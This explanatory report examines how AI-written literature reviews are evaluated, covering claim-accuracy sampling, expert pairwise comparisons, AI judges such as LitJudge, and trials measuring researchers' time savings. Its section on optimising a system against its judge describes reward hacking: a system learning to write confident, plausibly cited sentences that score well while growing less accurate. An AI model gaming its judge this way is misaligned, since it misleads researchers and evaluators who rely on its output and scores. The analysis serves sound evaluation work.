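| Finding from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

With only 19 synthesis statements, the true accuracy for that type could be from about 36% to 77%. They were still probably less accurate than the others, since a gap this wide would seldom arise by chance. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos confuses statistical significance with scientific importance, and their evaluators noted its "excessively strong claims". In one project, for example, Kosmos ruled out an explanation for changes in the brains of cooled mice, even though the data showed only the amounts of various chemicals at one moment, which isn't enough to tell how fast the brain was making them.

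The overall figure of 79.4% is therefore a poor guide to the sentences readers care about most. More than half of the sample were data analysis results. A literature review contains few of those and many more claims about what several papers show together, so an evaluator should report accuracy for each type of statement separately.

### How many claims to check

Suppose that an expert checks 40 randomly chosen claims in a long report and finds no errors. The report may still contain some. If a share *p* of its claims is false, the chance of drawing 40 true ones is about (1 − *p*)<sup>40</sup>. The highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

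$$(1-p)^{40} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/40} \approx 0.072.$$

If the expert checks 40 claims and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 7%, which would mean about a dozen false claims in a report with 200. To get this upper limit below 5%, the expert would need to check 59 claims without finding an error. To get it below 1%, they would need to check 299.

This calculation assumes the expert notices every error. If the expert catches only a share *c*, the limit becomes 0.072/*c*. The unaided specialists in the DeepFact study caught between 53% and 72% of the inserted errors, which would put the limit at 10% to 14%. The GPT-5 checker that Bianchi and colleagues used caught 60%, which gives 12%. An evaluator can measure *c* by hiding some altered claims in the sample, as the DeepFact team did, ideally with about as many true claims as false ones.

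An expert who checks a random sample of claims may spend most of their time on background facts. DeepFact instead rated each claim's importance on a five-point scale, took most of its sample from the top two levels, and was more likely to select claims that an AI checker doubted. This finds more of the errors that matter, but it also makes the raw error rate too high, so the rate needs correcting.

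For example, say an AI checker doubts 40 of a report's 200 claims. The expert checks 20 of the doubtful claims and finds eight errors, then checks 20 of the other 160 and finds one. The raw rate is 9 out of 40, or 22.5%. Weighting each group by its size gives

$$\frac{40 \times \frac{8}{20} + 160 \times \frac{1}{20}}{200} = \frac{16 + 8}{200} = 12\%.$$

The sample should include sentences without a citation, which a check of references alone would skip. It should also come from many reports if the aim is to judge a system rather than a single report. Claims in one report tend to share sources and misunderstandings, so 40 claims from one report are weaker evidence about the system than four claims from each of ten. DeepFact therefore treats each report, not each claim, as the independent unit when calculating its margins of error.

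## Asking experts to compare whole reviews, and testing AI judges against them

A report can cite the right papers and describe them accurately but still be of little use because it doesn't explain how the results fit together or which open questions matter. Counting papers, citations or true claims won't reveal this problem. The usual alternative is to show experts two reviews of the same topic and ask which one they would rather start from. Expert time is expensive, so developers often use an AI judge instead. That is safe only if someone has compared the judge's choices with those of experts.

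### Setting up an expert comparison

The evaluator has to decide who counts as an expert. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) compared AI-written reviews with human-edited versions. The AI text seemed competent at first, and its main fault, discussing the papers in general terms, is hard to notice without knowing the field. Some studies accept anyone who has published in a broad area. *Expert evaluation of LLM world models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on a single subject, high-temperature superconductivity, and its co-authors include several leading researchers in that subject. Narrow expertise probably matters in AI research too, as DeepFact's pilot work suggested.

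Removing names is not enough to blind the judges. Language models tend to use bold text and bullet points, so a judge may recognise an AI draft by its formatting. The evaluator can convert both drafts to plain text and, after each vote, ask the judges to guess which draft a person wrote. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

As with rubric scores, length can decide the result, so the evaluator should impose a limit or record the lengths and adjust for them.

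Experts can score each review or choose the better of two. Scores show how good a review is in absolute terms, but people use scales differently, as the two experts in the Spanish plume test did. Choosing between two reviews is easier to do consistently, but one wins even if both are poor, so some studies let judges mark both as bad.

It helps to ask experts about several qualities separately, because a single overall vote can hide a reviewer's strengths and weaknesses. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI-written peer reviews of papers in *Nature*-family journals. The AI reviewers raised significant problems more often than the best human reviewer of each paper, but more of their points were wrong.

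Evaluators also need a rule for counting ties. Suppose an AI draft wins 20 of 100 comparisons, loses 50 and ties 30. Its win rate is 29% if the evaluator drops the ties and 35% if each tie counts as half a win.

### How LitReview Arena collected its votes

For *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 105 annotators with experience writing AI papers. The topics came from AI surveys published between 2022 and 2025 with more than 50 citations each. A language model reduced each survey to a short topic, and the task was to review the literature on it. The team matched annotators to topics by asking about their research areas, their publications and the papers they knew best.

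The annotators saw two drafts side by side, without names and in random order, and could look up the cited papers. They chose draft A, draft B, a tie or "both bad" on each of five criteria:

- Literature coverage: which draft cites a more complete set of relevant papers.
- Claim support: which draft has citations that better support its main claims.
- Structure: which draft does more to group earlier work into categories or comparisons that show how the approaches relate.
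- Research suggestions: which draft identifies more important and less obvious gaps.
- Overall utility: which draft a researcher would prefer as a starting point.

The instructions warned against rewarding fluent writing, long reference lists or generic remarks about future work. *OmniScientist* (2025), which describes the wider platform that LitReview Arena belongs to, shows why the warning about reference lists was needed. It found that citation counts had an almost decisive effect on votes when one draft had far more citations than the other.

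The team collected about 3,000 judgments, each with five votes. The judgments covered drafts by humans, four AI research agents, and five language models without an agent's search process.

### From votes to ratings

The team turned the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a single number, its rating. The chance that system A beats system B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

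$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings mean a 50% chance of winning a vote, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and 400 points means 91%. Software chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes as likely as possible, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The Elo system in chess uses the same formula but updates the ratings after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. The Bradley–Terry model uses all the votes at once, so their order doesn't matter.

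For overall utility, human drafts had a rating of 1668.8 and GPT-5.2, the best AI system, had 1449.1. GPT-5.2's chance of beating a human draft is therefore

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(1668.8 - 1449.1)/400}} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{0.549}} \approx \frac{1}{4.54} \approx 0.22.$$

The same calculation for each criterion gives the last column of this table.

| Criterion | Human drafts | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2's chance against a human draft |
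|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 1787 | 1633 | 29% |
| Claim support | 1566 | 1537 | 46% |
| Structure | 1503 | 1322 | 26% |
| Research suggestions | 1522 | 1273 | 19% |
| Overall utility | 1669 | 1449 | 22% |

Human drafts came first on all five criteria. GPT-5.2 nearly matched them on claim support but was far behind on structure and research suggestions. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research did better than GPT-5.2 on suggestions, where it had a 24% chance of beating a human draft.

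Because only the differences between ratings matter, comparing ratings as percentages is meaningless. LitReview Arena reports that agents outperform plain language models "by over 60%", which appears to come from dividing their average ratings, 1182 and 721. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut that figure to 27% without changing any predicted win rates. The difference of 460 points is meaningful, and implies that an average agent would beat an average plain language model about 93% of the time.

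More computation didn't reliably produce a better review, though. GPT-5.2 used about 38,000 tokens per review and beat Sonar, which used 322,000. Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't act as an agent, used only about 5,500 and had an 82% chance of beating OpenAI's deep research agent.

### Which systems won 23% of the time?

In the main result, AI systems won 208 of 904 decisive matches (23.0%) against human drafts on overall utility. Zhao, Chen and colleagues describe this as the win rate of "the strongest current systems" in one place and of all non-human systems in another.

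The ratings fit the first description much better. They imply that GPT-5.2 has a 22% chance of beating a human draft, Sonar 10% and every other system less than 5%. If all nine had been compared with human drafts equally often, they would have won about 5% of those comparisons. No mixture of the nine could average more than 22%, so the figure makes sense only for GPT-5.2.

The number of matches suggests the opposite. The ten sources of drafts make 45 possible pairings, and 904 decisive matches would be about 30% of all the judgments, far too many for one pairing unless the team sampled it much more often than the others. The ratings and the win rate may come from different sets of votes. An earlier anonymous version of *LitReview Arena* had the same ratings and win rate but gave the number of votes as 4,984 in its abstract and about 3,000 in the text. The team has released its data, so anyone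 could count the matches for each system. Until someone does, 23% is a reasonable estimate for GPT-5.2 and probably much too high for the other eight.

The team got a better result when it tested two systems built for this kind of work, Open Deep Research and SurveyForge, on a subset of the topics. Their ratings imply a 39% and a 35% chance, respectively, of beating a human draft. Open Deep Research almost matched the human drafts on structure, with a 48% chance, but did worse on coverage (32%) and claim support (30%). So the weakness in structure isn't common to all AI systems, and a purpose-built process may correct it.

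The team concludes that experts care more about structure and suggestions than about coverage, because the rankings on those two criteria were closer to the overall ranking. The correlations were 0.99 for structure, 0.96 for suggestions and 0.90 for coverage, where 1 means an identical order. With only ten entries, these differences are too small to prove much. A correlation of 0.99 means that two adjacent entries swapped places, and one model, Grok 4, accounts for more than half of the gap between coverage's 0.90 and 1.

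Two example comparisons in the paper also fit this conclusion poorly. For a review of how to validate medical image analysis, the expert preferred one draft's structure but chose the other overall because it was broader and explained the clinical risks. For a review of the brain's dopamine reward system, the expert preferred Claude Opus 4.5's draft on structure but Grok 4's on everything else, and criticised Claude's for not mentioning that the dopamine circuit has no unified explanation.

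### Who wrote the human drafts?

Zhao, Chen and colleagues call the human texts "expert-written" but don't say where they came from. The texts may be all or part of the published surveys that supplied the topics, or someone may have written them for the study. The 23% would mean something quite different in each case.

A published survey sets a very high standard for comparison, since several specialists may have worked on it for months and revised it after peer review. It would also be hard to disguise, even with the authors' names hidden. The surveys behind the topics are well cited, and the team chose annotators for their knowledge of the subject, so some of them may have already read the survey.

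If people wrote the drafts for the study, annotators would be less likely to recognise them, but the result would depend on how much time the writers had and what tools they could use. The team doesn't report the length of the drafts or any test of whether annotators could tell human from AI writing. The anonymous version also acknowledges that pairwise votes don't fully separate style from substance.

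### Why OpenScholar's experts preferred the AI answers

The expert study of OpenScholar found nearly the opposite. It used part of ScholarQABench, for which Asai and colleagues collected 2,967 expert-written questions that require several papers to answer. Most have no reference answer, but experts wrote full answers with citations for 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine. These experts were PhD students or researchers with doctorates, and had more than three years of experience and several first-author papers. They could use ordinary search engines but no AI tools, and spent an average of 56 minutes on each question and answer.

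Sixteen scientists then compared the human answers with AI ones. They preferred the AI answer 51% of the time when it came from OpenScholar's small model and 70% of the time when it came from its GPT-4o version. They preferred answers from GPT-4o without retrieval only about 31% of the time, mainly because those answers covered too little.

| | LitReview Arena | OpenScholar's expert study |
|---|---|---|
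| Task | Review a whole AI topic | Answer a specific research question |
| Human text | Origin not stated | Written for the study in about an hour |
| Judges | 105 people with experience of writing AI papers | 16 scientists from several fields |
| Average length | Not reported | AI: 706 and 1,447 words; human: 424 words |
| AI win rate | 23% | 51% and 70% |

The lengths come from Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* (2026), which reported on the *Nature* version of the study. Asai and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to the greater breadth and depth of the AI answers, and an answer of 1,447 words has an obvious advantage in both over one of 424. Researchers may want the extra material, so preferring the longer answer isn't necessarily a bias, but the study can't show whether the AI systems would have won at equal length.

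The task also suited the AI systems, because answering a specific question takes a few relevant papers and a clear summary, while reviewing a whole topic takes a way to organise it. OpenScholar's judges rated relevance, coverage, organisation and usefulness, but not research suggestions, on which GPT-5.2 did worst in LitReview Arena.

The two results are compatible because an AI answer can be better than what a good researcher writes in an hour and still be worse than a careful survey. The OpenScholar result is more relevant to someone who needs a quick answer, and the LitReview Arena result to someone who wants an overview of a field.

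Neither study covers the models of late 2026. OpenScholar's comparison used models from 2024, and the main systems in LitReview Arena date from 2025. The plume test used newer models, and its experts gave higher marks for accuracy than for insight, which fits the pattern in LitReview Arena. But the experts had no human-written text for comparison, so their scores don't show whether the gap between AI and human reviews has narrowed.

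### SciArena, and how often experts agree

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison without human-written answers. Researchers submitted their own questions, about a quarter of which asked for the state of the art in some field. For each question, the platform retrieved 30 passages and gave the same ones to two randomly chosen models. This tests how well models write from sources, since neither can win by searching better. The platform also told the models to write plain text and used another model to make the formatting consistent.

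By January 2026, SciArena had 20,832 votes on 47 models. OpenAI's o3 came first with a rating of 1151, ahead of Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5. The leaders were close, and o3 had only a 54% chance of beating GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an above-average rating of 1061 in SciArena but finished last in LitReview Arena. The most likely reason is that SciArena supplied it with papers, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

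Voters in SciArena favoured longer answers, but less strongly than voters in general chatbot comparisons do. The number of citations had little effect on their votes, whereas *OmniScientist* describes a strong effect, perhaps because SciArena's models all chose from the same 30 passages and their reference lists differed less. Voters did favour answers whose citations supported the text, and they penalised irrelevant or contradictory citations.

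SciArena also measured how consistent the votes were. For 400 comparisons, a second expert from a closely related field voted independently and agreed with the first 82% of the time. Experts who judged the same pair again at least two weeks later repeated their vote 94% of the time. Each expert's preferences are evidently stable, and most disagreement comes from real differences between experts.

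An agreement rate of 82% also sets a limit for AI judges. Suppose there is a majority view on each pair and every expert independently matches it with probability *q*. Two experts then agree if both match it or both depart from it:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.82, \qquad q = 0.9.$$

Even an AI judge that always chose the majority view would match a single expert's vote only about 90% of the time. This estimate ignores ties, but it gives a rough upper limit.

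In LitReview Arena, experts agreed 86% of the time on overall utility and 83% on coverage, but only 64% on structure and 56% on both claim support and research suggestions. They could agree on which draft was better without agreeing on why. The figures probably come from only 36 comparisons, since all five match a whole number divided by 36 (31/36 is 86.1%, for example). With a sample that small, the true agreement on research suggestions could be anywhere from about 39% to 72%.

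Agreement is lower still when experts have to write the standard themselves. For ten computer science questions in ScholarQABench, two experts each wrote a rubric, and Asai and colleagues scored the same four AI systems with both. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.79, which fell to 0.60 without the general criteria, such as length and citations, that were the same in both rubrics.

### How well AI judges match the experts

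SciArena tested AI judges by asking various models to predict which answer an expert had preferred in each of 2,000 votes. The best model, o3, was right 65.1% of the time, and GPT-5 was right 63.2% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time and the ceiling is roughly 90%, so o3 closed less than half of that gap.

A judge that is often wrong about single pairs can still rank systems correctly, because random errors cancel out over many comparisons, though errors that always favour the same kind of text do not. LitReview Arena tested Qwen3-235B, an open model from 2025, as a judge on 500 of its comparisons. The model's ranking correlated with the experts' ranking on overall utility at 0.467.

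Most of the disagreement was about the human drafts. The experts put them first, while Qwen put them eighth out of ten, with a rating of 310 against 2490 for GPT-5.2. At that distance, a human draft would almost never win. If the human drafts are left out, the two rankings of AI systems have a correlation of 0.97. They differ only in two swaps between neighbours, and each swap moves a Qwen system up a place. That could be chance, since the systems were close, but it is also what one would expect if the judge favoured text like its own. (The published ratings give a correlation of 0.64 for the full ranking, so the team may have calculated the 0.467 from the sample of 500 alone.)

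So this judge might be adequate for comparing AI systems with each other, but it can't show whether they write reviews as well as people do. *Deep Literature Survey Automation with an Iterative Workflow* (2025) reports that its system's surveys ranked above human-written ones on 60% of topics, in a pairwise ranking meant to improve on earlier automatic scores. A judge with Qwen's bias could produce a result like that even if experts preferred the human surveys.

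Adding a second AI judge doesn't necessarily help, because two judges may agree only because they share a bias. Qwen and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with each other about 75% of the time on overall utility, but Qwen agreed with the experts only 61% of the time. Zhao, Chen and colleagues suggest that both models reward polished writing. They also claim that experts agree with each other more than the AI judges do on structure and research suggestions, but in their figures the experts agreed less often (64% and 56%, against 75% and 74% for the judges).

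Scores from AI judges can also understate differences that experts see. In ScholarQABench, an AI judge gave GPT-4o an average of 4.01 out of 5 and OpenScholar's small model 4.12, but experts preferred GPT-4o's answers to human ones 31% of the time and the small model's 51% of the time.

### How LitJudge works

LitJudge is an attempt to bring an AI judge closer to the experts without retraining it. For each pair of drafts, the software adds three kinds of material to the judge's prompt:

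- Up to three earlier comparisons in which the drafts had a similar structure, together with the experts' votes. To find them, the software reduces each draft to its headings and opening sentences and compares how the paragraphs relate.
- Up to three earlier comparisons on similar topics, also with the experts' votes. These show the judge how much coverage and support the experts expected.
- Three research gaps from the human drafts, as examples of good suggestions. The software picks gaps that are relevant to the topic but different from one another.

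The judge then votes on the five criteria. This table shows how closely each judge's ranking matched the experts' on overall utility.

| Model used as judge | Simple prompt | LitJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

LitJudge with Qwen scored 0.78, according to the paper's abstract. The choice of model matters about as much as the method, since GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did roughly as well with a simple prompt as Qwen did with LitJudge. The widely quoted 0.47 is therefore the score of one weak judge and shouldn't be generalised to all AI judges.

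About half of Qwen's improvement came from having any examples, and the rest came from choosing relevant ones. When the team gave it the same number of randomly chosen examples, the correlation rose to 0.63.

Some of the gain may come from Qwen learning to recognise and favour human drafts, without getting better at judging quality. Its main error was to rank human drafts near the bottom, so correcting that alone would raise the correlation sharply. LitJudge could teach it to do so, because the sample research gaps come only from human drafts and experts chose human drafts in most of the earlier comparisons it supplies. Recalculating the correlations without the human drafts would show how much this matters.

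The team also used the same 500 comparisons for calibration and evaluation. If an example on the same topic contained one of the drafts under test, it would have given the judge an expert's opinion of that draft. This is less worrying because LitJudge transferred well to held-out AI subfields. But the abstract goes too far in calling LitJudge "comparable to inter-expert consistency", because it compares a correlation between rankings of ten systems with the rate at which two people agree on single pairs.

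### Optimising a system against its judge

A developer can use a judge like LitJudge to choose between prompts, to pick the best of several drafts, or to provide the reward in training. The judge's errors affect the result more in each successive use. If a system writes 20 drafts and keeps the one the judge rates highest, the judge has probably overrated that draft. Training repeats this selection thousands of times, so the system learns to produce whatever the judge rewards.

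The clearest danger is in judging claim support. LitJudge's prompt contains the drafts and the examples but not the cited papers, so it can only assess whether a sentence looks well supported, whereas the human annotators could open the papers to check. A system trained on LitJudge's votes could learn to write confident sentences with plausible citations, which would raise its score while making it less accurate.

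The judge is given gaps that earlier reviews identified when it scores research suggestions, so a system can score well by proposing similar work. Zhao, Chen and colleagues warn that this could amplify fashionable topics and familiar ways of writing, and discourage unconventional work. Using varied examples is meant to reduce the risk, but they all still come from existing reviews.

Training a judge to predict human scores doesn't ensure that it gives the right reasons, either. In *Survey Review*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared AI judges with human peer reviewers on 675 survey papers. They trained a judge based on Qwen3-32B, and its average error in predicting the reviewers' scores fell from 1.51 to 0.69, well below GPT-5.2's 1.15. But its explanations were no closer to the reviewers' than before training, scoring 0.36 on the team's scale, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5.2 and 0.48 for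 Claude Opus 4.5. A developer who optimised a system against this judge could easily improve the wrong things.

A high correlation across ten systems is also weak evidence that a judge can detect small changes to one system, which developers usually want to measure. The ratings in *LitReview Arena* range from 400 to 1669, so a fairly crude judge can put most of the systems in order. Telling version 12 of an agent from version 13 is much harder. The anonymous version of *LitReview Arena* recommends using LitJudge for everyday development and expert votes for periodic audits. For those audits to catch a system that has learned to score well with its judge without writing better reviews, the experts need new topics, and someone has to check the citations and claims separately.

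## Measuring the time a researcher saves

Even a review that experts rate highly may save its reader little time once checking is included. The net saving is

$$S = H - (P + V + R),$$

where *H* is the hours the researcher would need to do the review alone, *P* is the hours spent on prompting, *V* is verification time and *R* is the hours spent repairing errors that turn up later.

Suppose a review would take 20 hours by hand. The researcher spends one hour on the prompt, and the AI system returns a report with 60 key claims that take ten minutes each to check. Checking them all takes 10 hours, so if no errors turn up later, the researcher saves 20 − 1 − 10 = 9 hours. At five minutes a claim the saving is 14 hours, and at 19 minutes there is no saving. Ten minutes is probably enough to find the passage behind a citation and compare it with the sentence, but searching the wider literature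 to see whether the claim is true can easily take longer.

People who assess evidence for drug development describe a similar trade-off in the interviews for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026). One wrote database queries much faster with a language model, but reading the papers remained the slow part. Another stopped using AI to find literature after running into too many invented sources.

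Skipping verification raises *R*, and even careful verification doesn't reduce it to zero. The specialists in the DeepFact study missed 28% to 47% of the inserted errors. Suppose three of the 60 claims are false and the researcher misses one. If a colleague points out the mistake and it takes an hour to correct, the saving falls to 8 hours. If the mistake leads to a week on a pointless experiment, the researcher loses more time than the report saved.

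People working alone make mistakes too. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites research suggesting that about 15% of the data items people extract for systematic reviews contain errors, most of them minor. For a fair comparison, *H* has to include the time spent correcting these errors.

### How the saving depends on the use

The same report can save a lot of time for one purpose and almost none for another. The hours in this table are invented, but they show which terms change with the purpose.

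| Use | Alone | Prompting | Checking | Expected repair | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation in a new field | 20 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 16 |
| Related-work section | 20 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Choosing an experiment | 20 | 1 | 10 | 8 | 1 |

A newcomer who wants an overview might check a dozen claims, because later reading will probably correct a wrong first impression. The estimate of 16 hours saved is generous, though. The 20 hours of reading are partly for learning the field, and a newcomer who still has to read the main papers afterwards saves much less.

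Researchers who publish a related-work section vouch for every citation in it, so they need to check all 60 claims. An error that gets through is embarrassing but usually quick to fix.

A researcher choosing an experiment may rely on only six of the report's claims, but each could take an hour to check because the details of the set-up matter. The table also includes four hours to search for earlier attempts that the report left out. The repair figure assumes that the report adds a 10% chance of wasting 80 hours on the wrong experiment, an average loss of 8 hours. If the chance is 20%, the researcher loses 7 hours on average by using the report.

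Some errors never show up in *R*. For example, a researcher who drops an open question because of a false claim like those in Zyskind's test may never discover the mistake.

### Why people misjudge their own savings

The easiest way to estimate the saving is to ask users. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) did this for a system that helps with systematic reviews. 49% of participants said it saved them between a quarter and half of their usual time, and another 27% said it saved more than half. But participants had to guess how long the same work would have taken without the system, and people can be badly wrong about this.

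The best-known evidence comes from software development. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to either allow or forbid AI tools, which were mostly a code editor running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

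Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but their tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. At these rates, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and the developers would believe it had taken about 80. Outside experts were also wrong. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers 38%.

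Those tools are now nearly two years old, so the slowdown is poor evidence about current models. In August 2025, METR started a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut task times by an estimated 18% for the ten developers returning from the first trial and 4% for the 47 new ones. Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

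METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, which are the tasks that would show a large saving. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't tell how much time each task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

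Self-reports can also mislead even when people estimate the time correctly. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked about the value of the work, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. This is probably because people use AI for extra tasks that now take little time, such as building an interactive dashboard that the project didn't really need.

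It is easy to make the same mistake with literature reviews. A researcher who orders ten reports in a week might claim to have saved 200 hours, but would perhaps have done only one of those reviews by hand. *H* should include only work that the researcher would otherwise have done. Extra reports may add useful knowledge, but they don't save time.

### Designing a trial

A sound trial assigns researchers at random to work with or without AI and gives both groups the same question. It can also use two questions, with half the researchers using AI only for the first and the other half using it only for the second. This helps separate the tool's effect from differences in skill. Everyone needs the same library access and the same description of a finished review, or one group may simply stop earlier.

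Participants should record their hours as they work, including time spent prompting, checking and revising. Screen recordings help, because a researcher can do something else while an agent runs. Experts then grade the finished reviews without knowing which group produced them. A time saving means little if the quality is lower, so the trial has to report time and quality together.

A trial can instead fix the time and measure progress. In a small pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (a program for further training an existing model) run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A literature trial could similarly save each draft every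 hour and have experts grade all the saved versions.

Two weeks after the review, the organisers should test what the researchers understood, for example by asking them to explain without notes why two papers disagree, or to judge whether a new result fits the earlier ones. Someone who wrote the review by hand may do better, having read the papers, and will need less time for the next decision in that field. A trial that stops timing when the review is finished would miss this later saving. The organisers could also ask after three months which errors had been found and how long they took to fix, which would give a measured value for *R*.

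The trial needs enough people, because researchers differ a lot in how fast they read and write. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{(\ln r)^2}$$

researchers, where *r* is the time with AI divided by the time without it, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times. If *σ* is 0.5, which means that about two-thirds of people finish within a factor of 1.65 of the typical time, detecting a 25% saving takes about 48 researchers per group. For a tool that halves the time, eight or nine would do.

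Recruitment is harder now that many researchers won't work without AI. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) avoided this problem by recruiting social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and providing Claude Code to 400 of them, chosen at random. Half a year later, this group had begun 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but its members had not submitted or posted more papers. Researchers who had adopted such tools on their own produced more than those who hadn't, perhaps because productive people try new tools sooner. A study without random assignment could have mistaken that difference for an effect of the tool. However, six months is a short time to finish a paper, and the design leaves out the most enthusiastic users.

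Models also change faster than researchers can run trials. Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews in medicine, is addressing this with CESAR, which Tahmasebi and colleagues describe. CESAR compares several tools with one shared control group, a design borrowed from drug trials, and the organisers can add new tools or drop poor ones without starting again.

### Hours measured in literature work

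The most detailed comparison of AI-assisted and human-only work on a whole review comes from the Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation. In *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025), two junior researchers separately reviewed how the spread of technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. They worked between January and March 2024, and only one could use ChatGPT, Claude 2 and two AI search tools.

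| Phase | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for papers | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting papers | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

By the first draft, the researcher with AI had spent 36 fewer hours, a saving of 36%. Reviewers then judged that draft weaker, partly because it discussed its findings in isolation, and the extra revisions reduced the final saving to 27.25 hours, or 23%. Measuring only to the first draft would have overstated the hours saved by about a third.

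Selecting papers also took longer with AI. Egan and colleagues think the researcher without AI chose faster because they had engaged more deeply with the papers while scanning them. This is a small sign of the understanding that a later test should measure. Each group had only one person, so the whole difference could be due to the individuals. The reviewers also knew which draft was written with AI. Egan and colleagues call the work a case study and don't generalise from it.

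Most other measurements cover only one stage. In *How Much Time Does Artificial Intelligence Really Save in Evidence Synthesis?*, Bobrowska, Murton and colleagues found 56 studies of time or workload saved. Of these, 45 were about screening titles and abstracts, and none was about writing the synthesis itself. The median time saving was 60%, but it was based on only eight data points, and the team works for a consultancy that carries out such reviews.

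Screening produces the largest time savings because software can process many records at once. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, tested 11 models on three topics in materials science. They calculate that GPT-5.6 Sol could screen 10,000 records in about three and a half minutes for $41, with 120 requests running at once, while a person would need 83 hours, assuming two records a minute. They did not time a person doing the work, and their comparison leaves out the time needed to write the criteria and check the model's decisions.

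*Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* describes a much larger test in medicine, a two-year blinded programme that compared AI systems with completed human reviews. The programme covered 20,594 titles and abstracts, 2,066 full texts and 51,352 extracted data points. Under expert supervision, the extracted data were 98% to 100% accurate and 85% to 98% complete. The abstract concludes that AI substantially reduced manual effort, but it gives no figure in hours.

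The error rates suggest where researchers would still have to spend time. When screening titles and abstracts, the systems correctly rejected 68% to 89% of the irrelevant records, which would spare people a lot of reading. For full texts, the developers had set the systems to avoid losing relevant papers. The systems kept at least 99% of the relevant papers but rejected only 6% to 22% of the irrelevant ones, so a person would still have to read most of the irrelevant papers.

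*Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* (Colder Carras, Qureshi and colleagues, February 2026) compared short summaries of 15 biomedical papers written by two people and three versions of ChatGPT. Two assessors, who didn't know who had written each summary, found no clear difference in how well the summaries captured the main points. But according to one assessor, the odds of an error in a human summary were about a third of those in a ChatGPT summary, and according to the other, about a tenth. The first estimate is just short of statistical significance. The two people recorded how many minutes each summary took, but the study doesn't compare their times with ChatGPT's. Its results bear on *V* and *R*, since more errors mean more checking and repair.

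The largest recent claim appeared in December, in Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (2026). According to the paper it covers, by academics from Oxford and Imperial College London, AI could make reviews nearly 20 times faster with human oversight. This is probably the epidemiology test on seven pathogens, which used reviews by a group at Imperial and compared 385 hours of human labour with 20 hours using AI, a ratio of about 19. If so, the human figure is again an estimate. The models in that test had trouble extracting numbers, so a team that needed correct ones would have to spend many more hours checking them, and would save much less time than "20 times faster" suggests.

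### Testimony from experts using GPT-5

Scientists who use these systems sometimes describe much larger gains. OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025) presents case studies from mathematics, physics, biology, computer science and other fields. In one, immunologists had spent months trying to explain a change in human immune cells, and GPT-5 identified the likely mechanism within minutes from an unpublished chart. Researchers also report that the model's literature searches found references, connections and theses they hadn't known about. It could search by concept instead of keyword, including in other languages and hard-to-reach sources.

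These reports are expert testimony, not a measurement of time saved. A specialist is well placed to judge whether an unfamiliar thesis is relevant, so the reports are good evidence that GPT-5 can find useful sources. They don't show how often it does, or how many hours users spent on searches that found nothing useful. OpenAI calls the cases curated and "not a systematic sample", and warns that the model can invent plausible citations.

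The net-saving formula also works badly in such cases. If a researcher would never have found the thesis alone, *H* has no sensible value. The benefit is a better review, which blind grading could detect but a record of hours could not.

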